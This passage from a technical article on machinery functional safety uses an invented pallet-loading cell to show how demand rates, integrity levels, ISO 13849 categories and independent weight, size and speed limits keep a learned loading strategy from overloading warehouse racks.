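At one demand every two years, assuming that the first missed demand reveals the fault hardly changes the result, because a second demand seldom arrives before the test. At nine demands a year, a rate that depends on how close to its planning cap the strategy packs, the results with and without that assumption differ by a factor of five. A hidden fault lasts six months on average and lets through four or five heavy pallets, but only one if the first pallet reveals the fault.

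The middle column grows without limit because a broken scale can miss each additional heavy pallet. The right-hand column levels off at L, or 0.02, because each harmful event there requires a new failure, and the scale fails only once in 50 years. Beyond a few dozen demands a year, nearly every failure leads to one harmful event, so further demands barely raise the figure in that column.

#### Would anyone notice?

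PFH corresponds to the right-hand column. A basic assumption in ISO/TR 13849-3 is repair after a hazardous event. This is reasonable for most machines because people notice the failure, for example when a press doesn't stop as somebody reaches into it.

If the contactor has welded shut, an operator may notice that the conveyor is still running after the controller has ordered a stop. But if the load cells read 5 per cent low, a 985 kg pallet registers as 936 kg, nothing unusual happens, and the pallet looks like any other in the rack. For the load-cell fault, the middle column is the better estimate, and at 180 demands a year it is 90 times higher than the other estimate. A designer who used only PFH would miss this difference. The strategy's demand rate therefore still matters in high demand mode wherever a missed demand goes unnoticed.

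#### Testing more often

Both formulas give lower values when T is shorter, but the second gives a much lower value only if tests are frequent compared with demands. With nine demands a year, monthly proof tests reduce the right-hand figure from 0.018 to about 0.006. With 180 demands a year, they reduce it only from 0.0199 to 0.0187, because a demand nearly always occurs before a test can reveal the fault.

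The results depend on DT, the demand rate times the proof-test interval, so one demand a year has no special significance. A scale with 0.9 demands a year and a proof test every ten years officially operates in low demand mode, yet its results are 0.09 and 0.018, the same as with nine demands a year and yearly tests. The first edition of IEC 61508 dealt with this through a second criterion, that demands come at most twice as often as proof tests. IEC has since dropped that criterion, but HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* still includes it, along with the limit of one demand a year, as a condition for using the formula LT/2.

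The choice of measure can greatly affect the result, as Lundteigen and colleagues show with a valve that must open when the pressure in a gas drum gets too high, backed up by a mechanical safety device. By the PFD method, to keep hazardous events below one in 10,000 years, the operator would have to test the valve and its sensor 3.6 times a year at two demands a year, and 36 times a year at 20 demands. The higher demand rate also raises the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3. A target ten times stricter would mean 359 tests a year at 20 demands, which they consider unrealistic, partly because the tests themselves wear out the equipment. By the PFH method, the same equipment would fail at about 3.6 times the permitted rate, and more frequent testing would not change this because the PFH formula for a single channel contains no test interval.

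One recommendation is to count successful responses to demands as tests. This helps less than it seems to for a single scale, because a trip at 984 kg shows that the channel was working at that moment, but a demand reveals a broken channel only by letting the pallet through. The right-hand column already includes that effect.

### Two channels

With a second, separate scale and contactor, a demand can reveal that one channel has failed while the other still stops the pallet. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated such a pair in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*. When proof tests were far apart, the rate of hazardous events first rose with the demand rate, then fell over a range of higher demand rates, because more frequent demands revealed single failures before the other channel also failed.

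They found the standard PFD formula "exceedingly conservative" in this middle region, while the PFH formula could give results that were too low. They advise a more accurate analysis for any system that operates near this region. The benefit also depends on somebody recording each demand and checking both channels afterwards. If the operator just removes a carton and restarts the line, a failed second channel will remain unrepaired.

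For two independent channels with quick repairs, the low-demand formula reduces to PFDavg = (LT)²/3. With the pallet cell's values this is 0.00013, or 0.0012 missed demands a year at nine demands a year. But some failures disable both channels together. If these make up 2 per cent of all failures, the value built into ISO 13849-1's simplified method, they add another 0.0002 to PFDavg, which is more than the independent failures contribute. The total is about 0.003 missed demands a year, about a thirtieth of the single scale's rate. It is still proportional to the demand rate as long as faults stay hidden.

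### A trip point that is set wrongly

None of these formulas covers a systematic failure, such as a trip point mistakenly set to 1,080 kg. The probability of failure is then 1 for any pallet that weighs between 980 kg and 1,080 kg, so the number of missed demands equals the demand rate. If the strategy sends nine such pallets a year, all nine go into the racks, which is a hundred times the 0.09 in the table.

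Even a repair may not help if the technician fits new load cells but copies the old value. The IEC accepts that engineers must use qualitative methods and judgement to guard against such mistakes. A low demand rate is useful even when the calculated PFH is excellent, because it also limits the damage from mistakes that PFH does not include.

### Wear and automatic tests

Demands can also make the safety function itself less reliable. Contactors, relays and valves wear out mainly by switching, and manufacturers describe this with a figure called B10D, the number of operations after which 10 per cent of the components have failed dangerously. The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) follows from it:

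MTTFD = B10D/(0.1 × operations per year)

A hypothetical contactor with a B10D of one million operations has an MTTFD of more than 55,000 years at 180 demands a year, so wear from demands is irrelevant. At nine demands a year the formula does not apply, because ISO considers wear a minor cause of failure below about one operation a month. But if the same contactor also stops the conveyor for every weighing, it switches 180,000 times a year and its MTTFD drops to 56 years. The corresponding failure rate of 0.018 a year would account for nearly all of the 0.02 assumed for the whole channel. The contactor would also need replacing after five and a half years, when it reaches one million operations, because the formula is valid only up to that point. In the pallet cell, wear therefore becomes a concern only if the contactor also switches for other purposes or if the designer plans for a demand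 on every pallet.

The demand rate has a stronger effect in *Category 2*, the ISO 13849-1 design in which separate test equipment checks a single channel at intervals. ISO/TR 13849-3 includes the demand rate in the PFH calculation only for certain channels of this kind. The second formula above helps explain the ratio that Apfeld and colleagues mention, a hundred tests for every demand. If T is the time between automatic tests, the expression in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives between a failure and the next test. This probability is 0.5 per cent with a hundred tests per demand and 37 per cent with one.

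In the pallet cell, nine demands a year would require 900 tests, or one every six or seven hours. At 180 demands a year, the function would need a test after every tenth pallet. Counting every pallet as a demand would require a test every 1.2 seconds, which rules out any test that has to stop the conveyor. So a strategy that packs more tightly can invalidate the calculation for a Category 2 function without any change to the function itself. ISO's newer formulas accept other test rates, but fewer tests per demand result in a worse PFH.

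### The limit on what an ordinary control system may claim

The calculation so far takes D as given. When faults stay hidden, unprotected demands are proportional to D, so a manufacturer could try to make a mediocre scale acceptable by claiming that the strategy almost never overloads a pallet. IEC 61508-1 limits such claims.

The rule applies where failures of the ordinary control system place demands on a safety function, and where the designer does not want to designate that control system as safety-related. In its 1997 final draft of the first edition, IEC sets four conditions:

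- Data must support the claimed rate of dangerous failures. The data can come from operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database.
- The claimed rate must not be lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour.
- The designer must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and take them into account.
- The control system must be separate from the safety functions and independent of them.

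*Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System ...* (2025), from the automation company Omron, reproduces later IEC guidance that sets the same conditions. The 10⁻⁵ figure is the upper end of the SIL 1 range. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate for the control system is claiming the reliability of a safety function and has to build the system as one.

At 6,000 operating hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour is 0.06 a year, or about one in 17 years. This is the lowest rate of overweight pallets the manufacturer can claim if the strategy remains an ordinary part of the control system. Multiplying it by a PFDavg of 0.01 gives 0.0006 unprotected demands a year. To claim a lower figure, the manufacturer has to improve the scale or treat the strategy as safety-related.

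#### What this means for a learned strategy

The lower limit allows the manufacturer to claim nine demands a year for the pallet cell, because that rate is 1.5 × 10⁻³ an hour, 150 times the minimum. Mattiuzzo and colleagues require that the strategy "cannot" exceed the assumed demand rate, which is also compatible with the rule as long as the assumed rate is not close to zero.

The condition about data is much harder to meet. No industry database covers loading strategies, and most machine learning has no recognised reliability analysis. That leaves operating experience, but a month of records may become useless when the manufacturer retrains the strategy or the warehouse starts selling bottled water. IEC requires the designer to designate the control system as safety-related if any of the four conditions cannot be met. Read literally, this requirement would make the whole control system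 safety-related if it used a learned strategy without good data, whatever failure rate the manufacturer claimed. The system's SIL would then have to follow from the claimed rate, but nine failures a year is far too many even for SIL 1, and the clause does not cover this case.

It is also unclear what counts as a failure. Suppose the strategy plans a 975 kg pallet and the actual pallet weighs 982 kg because a few cartons are heavier than listed. The strategy has arguably done what its developers wanted, so a manufacturer could argue that the clause does not apply. But a note to the same clause exempts a control system from designation only if the safety functions are adequate for its "normal demand rate". The sensible reading is to count all such pallets, because the scale has to cope with them and the load on the rack is the same whether or not they are called failures.

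### Does the strategy need an integrity level of its own?

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that an AI system gets its SIL in the same way as any other control system. In the hazard analysis, analysts treat the system as a black box and work out what happens if it behaves wrongly, so it makes no difference whether the box contains relays or a neural network. The contents matter later, when somebody has to show that the system reaches its SIL.

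They regard most machine learning as a form of statistics, so a learned model will make some wrong decisions, and these errors count toward the allowance for random dangerous failures. In their example, a program learns from samples to sort objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. SIL 1 permits a PFDavg of up to 0.1. They give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, then divide the algorithm's 0.05 into 0.025 for wrong classifications and 0.025 for the uncertainty of what the program learned from a limited sample.

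This allowance is per demand, so if the learned model were the safety function, its PFH would depend directly on the demand rate, which the usual machinery calculation leaves out. If a camera model replaced the scale and missed 2.5 per cent of overweight pallets, it would miss an average of 0.225 pallets a year with nine demands and 4.5 with 180. The number would not level off as it does for a scale whose first missed pallet leads to a repair, because the model would have no broken component to replace.

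When the strategy is outside the safety function, its error rate per pallet determines the demand rate. Nine demands a year means one overweight pallet in 20,000, and an error rate of 5 per cent would mean 9,000 demands a year. The errors may also come in groups. Braband and Schäbe note that a model that misclassifies one point is likely to misclassify its neighbours too. A strategy that misjudges one type of carton could produce all nine of the year's overweight pallets in the week when that carton is on sale. If the fault in the scale stays hidden, the long-run average is still 0.09 missed demands a year, but the misses will tend to come several at a time.

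The paper's method needs a known statistical model and representative data. The paper describes its example as academic, and a loading strategy that chooses among thousands of arrangements is much further from meeting these conditions. Relying on experience alone is no easier, because by the paper's figures SIL 1 requires three million hours without a failure, which is 500 years for one pallet cell. Five hundred cells could collect those hours in a year, but only if they all ran the same strategy in similar conditions.

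Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid this assessment. Either the AI's behaviour has no critical consequences, or a sufficiently simple conventional system with the necessary SIL detects and blocks every dangerous decision. The pallet cell uses a slight variation of the second, in which the scale checks the finished pallet instead of the decision. The conventional system then has to "take over full responsibility for safety", however many heavy pallets the strategy sends.

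## Specifying and building a weight or dimension limit

Before a conventional scale can take over protecting the racks, its designer has to decide what it measures, the reading at which it acts and what it switches off. The 980 kg trip point follows from the load that could damage a rack and the possible error in a working scale's reading.

### From the rack rating to the trip point

The hazard limit is the lowest load rating of anything that carries the pallet. In the pallet cell this is the rack's 1,000 kg, since the conveyor and crane can carry more. The rating and the measurement must also include the same items. A wooden pallet weighs about 25 kg, so the designer needs to know whether the rack supplier included it in the 1,000 kg. Here the supplier did, and the scale weighs the pallet together with its load.

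The trip point has to be so low that a pallet above 1,000 kg can never show a smaller reading. The designer therefore adds up everything that could make the reading too low, or the pallet heavier afterwards. These figures are invented, like the rest of the cell:

| Source of error | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the load cells and their electronics | 3 kg |
| Drift between calibrations, including temperature | 4 kg |
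| Vibration, because the pallet is moving | 5 kg |
| Wrong zero, for example from debris on the scale when someone reset it | 2 kg |
| Film and labels added after weighing | 2 kg |
| Total | 16 kg |

Subtracting 16 kg from 1,000 kg gives 984 kg. Rounding down to 980 kg leaves a reserve of 4 kg.

Plain addition is the better choice for a limit that guards against a collapsing rack, although it assumes that every error is at its worst at the same moment. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 7 kg for the four measurement errors and 9 kg with the film. That would allow a trip point of 990 kg, or 10 kg more on every pallet. But this method suits errors that change from one pallet to the next, such as vibration. A scale that has drifted is wrong in the same direction for every pallet until somebody recalibrates it.

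The 14 kg measurement error can also make a pallet read heavier than it is. A pallet that weighs 966 kg can read 980 kg and stop the conveyor, while one that weighs 993 kg can pass. Neither endangers the rack, but a noisier scale will cause more demands on the safety function even if the strategy stays the same, and the planning cap has to allow for that.

These allowances apply to a working scale. If a damaged load cell makes the scale read 5 per cent low, the error near the limit is 50 kg, and a margin large enough to cover it would waste much of the rack. Such faults are a reason to install a second scale.

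The table includes no allowance for stopping because the pallet does not get heavier while the conveyor slows down, but the pallet does keep moving. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, divides a robot's stopping time into a reaction time and a braking time, and the same division works for a conveyor. If the belt runs at 0.3 m/s, the scale needs 0.6 seconds to settle, and the controller and contactor take another 0.1 seconds, the pallet travels 21 cm before the belt starts to slow. It coasts another 6 cm in the 0.4 seconds before it stops. The total of 27 cm is no problem if the crane picks up pallets two metres further on. Braking distance depends on load and speed, so the designer should measure it with an overweight pallet at full belt speed.

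For a robot arm that must stay inside a fence, the distance the arm travels while stopping is subtracted from the limit. DGUV says that the switch has to act before the arm enters the hazard zone. The allowance needed depends on the arm's speed.

### The same calculation for an overhanging carton

The size function uses millimetres of clearance in place of kilograms. Suppose that at the narrowest point of the aisle, the edge of a centred pallet is 75 mm from the nearest upright. The pallet may sit 20 mm off centre on the crane, the crane's mast may sway by 10 mm, the cartons may shift by 15 mm when the crane accelerates, and the light beams may be 5 mm out of position. Subtracting these allowances leaves 25 mm, so the beams stand that far outside the pallet's edge, and any carton that breaks one stops the conveyor.

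The allowance for shifting cartons is the least certain of these figures because it depends on how the strategy stacks them. If a retrained strategy builds tall columns of smooth cartons, 15 mm may be too little, even if the beams work correctly. The designer can reduce this dependence by having the pallet wrapped in film before it reaches the frame, or by checking the load's position again on the crane.

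On a moving pallet, a vertical beam on each side detects a carton that sticks out sideways, and a horizontal beam above detects one that is too high. Neither detects a carton that sticks out at the front, because the front of every pallet has to pass through the frame. To detect this, either the pallet has to stand still at a known position between two more beams, or the controller has to calculate the loaded pallet's length from the belt speed. If the controller uses belt speed, the speed sensor becomes part of the safety function.

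### What the specification has to state

Engineers record these decisions in a *safety requirements specification*, the document against which others later build and check the function. Hauke and colleagues list the characteristics that a designer has to settle for each safety function. For the pallet cell's weight function, the specification might read:

| Item | Weight function |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Total weight of the finished pallet, including the wood |
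| Trip point | 980 kg on either of two scales (hazard limit 1,000 kg, allowances attached) |
| Response time | Power off within 0.7 s of the pallet resting on the scale, standstill within 1.1 s |
| Safe state | Conveyor stationary, pallet outside the aisle |
| Reaction to a fault | The same stop if a reading is missing or the scales differ by more than 30 kg |
| Power failure | No restart until the controller has weighed the pallet again |
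| Reset | By hand, with a view of the scales, after someone has lightened the pallet |
| Operating modes | Active whenever the conveyor can move a pallet towards the aisle |
| Priority | Overrides every production command |
| Required level | PL d |
| Assumed demand rate | No more than nine a year |

Operating modes are easy to get wrong. If the function works only in automatic mode, an operator who moves a stuck pallet forward in manual mode can send 1,050 kg into the aisle even if no equipment has failed. DGUV recommends placing the reset button outside the protected area, where the person pressing it can see the hazard, and having the controller detect a button that is stuck or taped down.

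The last row gives the condition under which Mattiuzzo and colleagues judged the pallet robot harmless. If the specification omits the figure, nobody can later establish that the strategy has exceeded it.

#### Why PL d?

The required level comes from a *risk graph*, a decision tree with three questions. Two of the answers are fixed because a collapsing rack can kill and a person standing under it could hardly get out of the way. The third question concerns exposure, which according to Hauke and colleagues counts as low if people enter the danger zone no more than once every 15 minutes and spend no more than a twentieth of the operating time there, or 300 hours a year for the pallet cell. If exposure is low, the graph leads to PL d. If the warehouse puts a packing table beside the racks and somebody works there all day, the graph leads to PL e, and moving the table would be cheaper than building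 a weight function that meets the higher level.

The standard permits a performance level one step lower if the hazardous event is unlikely, and the reliability of the ordinary control system can count as evidence of this. But a manufacturer who used that reliability to justify PL c would be relying on the learned strategy for safety. Hauke and colleagues also warn that software errors can cause hazardous events even when the hardware is reliable. The designer of the pallet cell should stay with PL d.

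### Sensors, logic and actuators

A load cell is a piece of metal that bends slightly under weight. Strain gauges glued to it change their electrical resistance as it bends, and an amplifier turns that change into a signal. Wherever possible, the design should make a broken part look like an overweight pallet. Many amplifiers, for example, send a current of 4 milliamperes at zero load, so a current of zero can only mean a broken wire. Light beams fail in a similar way, since a dead lamp and an overhanging carton both leave the receiver dark. However, shiny film can reflect light around the carton and into the receiver, leaving the overhang undetected.

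The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies the same idea to protective devices, mainly those that keep people away from moving parts. If one of the device's components is missing or fails, that must prevent the moving parts from starting or must stop them.

For the actuator, the designer can choose between contactors that cut power to the conveyor and a steel stop that blocks the outfeed. A spring holds the stop up in front of every pallet until the controller releases it. The stop has the advantage that it stays up if the controller is dead, whereas a contactor that has welded shut lets the conveyor keep running. But the stop moves for every pallet, 180,000 times a year, and wears as a result. Contactors that open only for overweight pallets hardly wear, though they may stick unnoticed between demands. With two contactors in series, either can stop the motor if the other has welded.

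The function should switch off no more than it needs to. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a guard door that stops five drives, although only two of them endanger the person at the door. If all five belong to the safety function, the calculation includes all their failure rates, and the total may be too high for the required level. In the pallet cell, only the conveyor into the aisle belongs to the weight function. The robot arm may also stop to keep cartons from piling up, but that stop is for production and is not part of the weight function.

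### Categories, and one estimate of the Performance Level

ISO 13849-1 sorts control systems into five *Categories* by how they behave when a part fails. Hauke and colleagues describe the 2015 edition; ISO revised the standard in 2023 but kept the Categories.

| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | The function can fail | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The function can fail, but less often | c |
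| 2 | One channel with separate test equipment | The function can fail until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | The function still works, but some faults stay hidden | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels with very thorough fault detection | The function still works, and faults come to light in time or do no harm when they accumulate | e |

A single scale without test equipment cannot reach PL d, however reliable it is. With one dangerous failure in 50 years, the figure used so far for the single channel, it would also fail dangerously two to three times as often as PL d allows. For nine demands a year, Category 2 would need about 900 automatic tests a year. That leaves Category 3, which the robot standards also normally require for a robot's safety functions. The pallet therefore rolls over two separate scales, a safety controller reads both, and two contactors in series switch the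 motor.

Three properties of this design determine its PL: how reliable each channel is, how many of its own faults the system detects, and how well the design prevents both channels from failing together.

#### Reliability of each channel

Failure rates add up along a channel, so the mean times to dangerous failure (MTTFD) combine like this:

1/MTTFD = 1/MTTFD₁ + 1/MTTFD₂ + …

Suppose each scale has four load cells, each with an MTTFD of 1,000 years, and an amplifier with an MTTFD of 200 years. Their dangerous failure rates add up to 4/1,000 + 1/200 = 0.009 a year, which corresponds to an MTTFD of 111 years. The standard caps the MTTFD of a Category 3 channel at 100 years so that good component data can't make up for a weak structure.

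If the buyer saved money on the second scale and chose one with an MTTFD of 30 years, the standard would use an average of the two channels, C₁ and C₂:

MTTFD = ⅔ × [C₁ + C₂ − 1/(1/C₁ + 1/C₂)]

With 100 and 30 years, this gives 71 years. Hauke and colleagues generally recommend channels of similar reliability.

#### Diagnostic coverage

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system itself detects. The standard classes coverage below 60 per cent as none, 60 to 90 per cent as low, 90 to 99 per cent as medium, and 99 per cent or more as high. For the whole system, it uses an average that gives more weight to less reliable parts.

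The two scales weigh the same pallet within seconds of each other, so the controller can compare their readings 30 times an hour. Two healthy scales can differ by 28 kg if each is off by 14 kg in opposite directions, so the specification sets the alarm at 30 kg. A scale that reads 5 per cent low is off by 30 kg on a 600 kg pallet, so the comparison should reveal the fault on one of the next heavier pallets, long before an overweight one arrives. With a single scale, the same fault could stay hidden until the yearly proof test. Smaller errors can escape the comparison, leaving only the healthy scale to protect the rack, so the estimate credits the comparison with just 60 per cent.

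The contactors have auxiliary contacts, mechanically linked to the main ones, which the controller uses to check whether a contactor has opened. In one of their examples, Hauke and colleagues credit this kind of monitoring with 99 per cent diagnostic coverage. The estimate for the pallet cell again uses 60 per cent, because the controller can detect a weld only when the contactors switch, and there are only nine demands a year. Switching the conveyor off through the contactors at the end of every shift would reveal a weld sooner.

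#### Common-cause failure

A second scale is of little use if the same event disables both. The standard's checklist awards points for eight countermeasures and requires at least 65 out of 100:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies or designs in the two channels | 20 |
| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 |
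| Protection against overload | 15 |
| Protection against heat, damp, vibration and the like | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible common causes during development | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintenance staff | 5 |

Two identical scales get no points for using different technologies, but they can pass with 65 points from separate cables (15), overvoltage protection (15), shielding (25) and suitable housings (10). The designer must claim either all the points for a measure or none.

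This result does not rule out an error shared by both scales. If a technician calibrates both with a test weight marked 980 kg that really weighs 1,030 kg, their readings will agree, and both will let an overloaded pallet through. Training might prevent this, but it is worth only 5 points, and the pallet cell passes without it. Calibrating each scale with a test weight from a different supplier would be a cheap addition.

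#### Adding up

A designer can look up the frequency of dangerous failures (PFH) for each part of the function and add the values. For a Category 3 subsystem with an MTTFD of 100 years and low diagnostic coverage, DGUV takes 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ an hour from the standard's table, and its example uses 1 × 10⁻⁸ for a bought-in safety controller. For the pallet cell this gives:

| Part | PFH |
|---|---|
| Two scales | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
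| Safety controller | 0.10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two contactors | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

The range for PL d is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so the weight function meets the numerical requirement by a factor of almost five. The expensive safety controller contributes only 5 per cent of the total, so a better one would barely reduce it. Better monitoring of the scales and contactors could reduce it noticeably. The function must also meet the requirements for software and systematic faults.

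### Relays or software

The same scales could also work with relays. Each scale would have an indicator with a contact that opens at 980 kg, and the two contacts would be wired in series in the circuit that keeps the conveyor running. Two contacts have four combinations of open and closed, and a technician can test them all in a few minutes. The main strength of relay logic is that someone can understand the whole function from a one-page wiring diagram.

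Software is harder to check. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in normal software and two or three in well-written software. Safety programs for machines are usually short, and programmers assemble them from ready-made blocks in a deliberately limited language. The standard still requires a written specification, a design, tests of the individual parts and the whole, and a final check against the specification. Any later change requires repeating the affected steps.

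In the weight function, however, the software controller can compare the scales' actual readings, which the relay circuit cannot do. A contact shows only whether a reading is above or below 980 kg, so the relay circuit can detect a disagreement only when a pallet opens one contact and leaves the other closed. At nine demands a year, this may take 667 running hours, whereas the controller compares the weights every two minutes. The diagnostic coverage used in the estimate for the scales depends on this comparison. DGUV likewise credits electronic monitoring of robots with better diagnosis, shorter reaction times and no limit switches to wear out.

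Both technologies can be tampered with. Anyone with a key to the cabinet can bridge a relay contact with a piece of wire, but the next person who opens the door can see the wire. Changing 980 to 1,020 in a program leaves no visible sign. A password helps prevent such a change, and a checksum helps detect it. The checksum is a number calculated from the whole program that changes when any part of the program does, so an inspector can compare it with the value recorded at acceptance.

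The Machinery Regulation requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass and that people can adjust them only by an intentional action. DGUV also advises designers to remove the motive for bypassing them. Few operators will want to raise a weight limit if they can lighten a pallet in two minutes at a convenient station, but if the job takes half an hour and a forklift, someone will eventually get the password and raise the limit.

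For the pallet cell, the safety controller is the better choice for weight because it can compare numbers. Relays are good enough for the side and height beams, which give only a yes-or-no signal. In either case, the last step is a pair of contactors.

### What independence requires

The weight-limit function needs its own measurement, a trip point that the learned controller cannot change, and a stop that does not rely on that controller. Each of these can fail in ways that a wiring diagram does not show.

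A separate scale avoids the errors of the product database only if the database cannot influence its readings. Maintenance software might, for example, adjust the scale's zero whenever its readings have differed from the planned weights for a week. If the database lists too low a weight for a popular carton, this adjustment would make the scale read too low as well. Calibration therefore has to use physical test weights. The scale may send data to the strategy, as long as the connection cannot carry anything back.

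The trip point should be a fixed value in the safety controller. Hauke and colleagues consider separation most thorough when safety and production software are written with different programming tools and run on different controllers. Many companies use one tool for both because it is cheaper. In that case, the production software must never overwrite a safety variable, and production and safety variables must not be linked with an "or". If the conveyor ran when either the safety controller or the production software released it, the production software could override the scale. With an "and", the production software can stop the conveyor but can't start it unless the safety controller also releases it.

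Software can also have indirect write access to a limit if it supplies the information that selects the limit. Suppose the upper rack levels carry only 800 kg and the safety controller switches between two trip points according to the pallet's destination. If the warehouse software or the learned strategy supplies the destination, it chooses the trip point, even though it cannot change either number. The weight function then needs its own way to determine where the pallet is going, such as a sensor on the crane that blocks the upper levels for any pallet above their limit. Otherwise the designer has to apply the lower limit to every pallet. The size function has the same problem if the permitted outline depends on a pallet type that the planner reports.

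The stop has to act directly on the conveyor's power. If the safety controller only sends a stop request to the computer that runs the strategy, a crash of that computer disables the protection just when the computer's behaviour is least predictable. For robots, DGUV describes a dedicated protective stop input with its own terminals. Even programs written entirely by people needed separate protection. DGUV notes that a robot's production program does not normally meet the safety requirements, so the robot needs an independent two-channel protective system above the program.

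The strategy's computer and the safety controller can use the same power supply, provided that a power failure stops the conveyor and that overvoltage cannot damage both channels. They can also share a network if the safety messages use a protocol made for the purpose. Such protocols are designed for networks that may lose, repeat, delay or corrupt messages, and they detect these errors with sequence numbers, time limits and checks on the content. The conveyor stops when messages fail to arrive, so a faulty planner that floods the network can interrupt production but cannot cause an overweight pallet to be let through.

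### Limiters already in use

Automated warehouses have long checked pallets before storage. IKI's *Pallet Load Profile Check* can detect excessive height, overhang, poor centring, excess weight and sagging, and many such systems inspect pallets at full conveyor speed. Gilgen's *Pallet conveyor system* also checks for hanging deck boards and for clearance around the pallet's feet. Neither a hanging board nor poor clearance would trip the pallet cell's two functions, though a loose board could presumably catch on a rack as easily as a carton could. The designer must therefore decide whether to treat a damaged pallet as a separate hazardous event.

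These checks exist because a pallet can differ from its recorded data. Durasevičius (2019), in *Development of Materials and Products Inspection System and Research of Its Efficiency*, set out to build a system that measures the real height and weight of pallets in a warehouse. IKI gives the purpose of its check as keeping unsuitable pallets from causing faults or damage in the storage system. A check that serves production in this way is not yet a safety function. The abstract of the European Patent Office's *EP 3464124 B1* describes sensors at a transfer station that establish whether a standing pallet and its goods lie wholly within a set outline, and a unit that outputs the result. To protect people, that result has to stop a machine, and the whole chain from sensor to motor needs a PL. An integrator who enters a purchased contour check in the risk assessment should ask the supplier for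 a PL.

Storage cranes have their own limiters. CEN's *Rail dependent storage and retrieval equipment* (2021), the European safety standard for such cranes, has sections on protection against overload and slack cables, on monitoring the load's position and on safety clearances. ISO (2026) states in its draft revision of ISO 13849-2 that a standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over the general ones. However, the crane standard covers racks only where they interface with the crane. If the pallet cell's crane is rated for 1,200 kg, its overload protection will let it lift an 1,100 kg pallet that the rack cannot hold. Whoever combines the crane, the racks and the robot is responsible for the rack limit.

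A stage hoist circuit that Hauke and colleagues calculate shows how much checking a simple limit can involve. The hoist carries its load on two cables. If the load gets stuck on the way down, a cable goes slack, and the load may later drop on someone. A switch on each cable detects the slack, and a microcontroller stops the descent. The microcontroller compares the two switches and periodically forces a brief change in one input signal to check that it would still detect a real change. A separate circuit monitors the microcontroller and can cut the power itself. The calculated rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, almost the same as for the pallet cell, but in Category 2. The hoist needs only PL c if skilled people operate it under supervision, and PL d otherwise.

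The pallet scale can use the same method. Between pallets, the controller switches a resistor into the load-cell circuit to simulate a known weight, then checks the reading. This tests the amplifier and the wiring, but it does not detect a piece of wood jammed under the scale and carrying part of the load.

Industrial robots come closest to the whole arrangement because they combine freely programmed movement with fixed limits. DGUV distinguishes the *maximum space*, which the arm, its tool and the workpiece can reach, from the *restricted space*, the smaller part of it to which limiting devices confine them. These devices can be steel stops, switches on the axes or monitoring software. Steel stops are easy to fit and need no logic, but they usually restrict the robot so much that they hinder production. New installations therefore tend to use monitoring software, which can set limits of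 a more useful shape. During set-up, the tool mounting may move at no more than 250 mm/s.

The robot standard, ISO 10218, normally requires the safety-related controls behind these limits to meet PL d with Category 3, although a thorough risk assessment can justify something else. DGUV's guide predates the standard's 2025 revision, so individual requirements may have changed. In the pallet cell, such limits apply to the arm whatever order the strategy chooses for the cartons. They keep the arm away from people but do not limit how much weight it puts on a pallet.

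## Limits for moving machines that depend on speed and position

A truck or robot arm keeps getting closer to an obstacle while it brakes, so its limit has to act farther from the obstacle at higher speeds. A single fixed distance is either too short for a fast machine or needlessly long for a slow one. A weight limit on a conveyor can use one fixed trip point because a pallet does not get heavier while the conveyor stops.

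### Stopping distance

Suppose a driverless truck takes finished pallets from the cell to the loading dock, and a learned controller chooses its route and speed. The truck and its figures are invented, like the cell. It travels at a speed v of 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk. After its scanner detects an obstacle, a reaction time t of 0.2 s passes before the brakes act, and the truck covers v × t in that time. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate a of 2 m/s². It needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a):

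Stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

For the truck, this is 0.30 m + 0.56 m = 0.86 m. The last column of the table adds a reserve of 0.1 m.

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Stopping distance | With reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.16 m | 0.26 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m | 0.55 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.56 m | 0.86 m | 0.96 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.25 m | 2.85 m | 2.95 m |

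Doubling the speed from 1.5 to 3 m/s more than triples the stopping distance, because the distance covered while braking grows with the square of the speed. Stopping distance also depends on the load and the floor. If a heavy pallet reduces the braking rate to 1.5 m/s², the truck needs 1.05 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. On a wet floor that allows only 1 m/s², it needs 1.43 m.

### Protective fields that grow with speed

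A *protective field* is the area around a machine in which any detected object triggers a stop. With a fixed field of 0.96 m, the truck could never drive up to a rack to put down a pallet. To avoid this, a safety controller can switch between stored fields according to speed: 0.26 m for speeds up to 0.5 m/s, 0.55 m up to 1 m/s and 0.96 m up to 1.5 m/s. Each field must suit the highest speed in its range. The self-navigating truck in the ISO report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards also adjusts the field to the truck's position, within a preset boundary.

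The safety controller needs its own speed sensors, because a learned controller that reported the speed would in effect determine its own limit.

People also move while the machine is stopping. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, covers this with a simple formula, which Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, apply to a walking robot behind a light curtain:

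S = K × T + C

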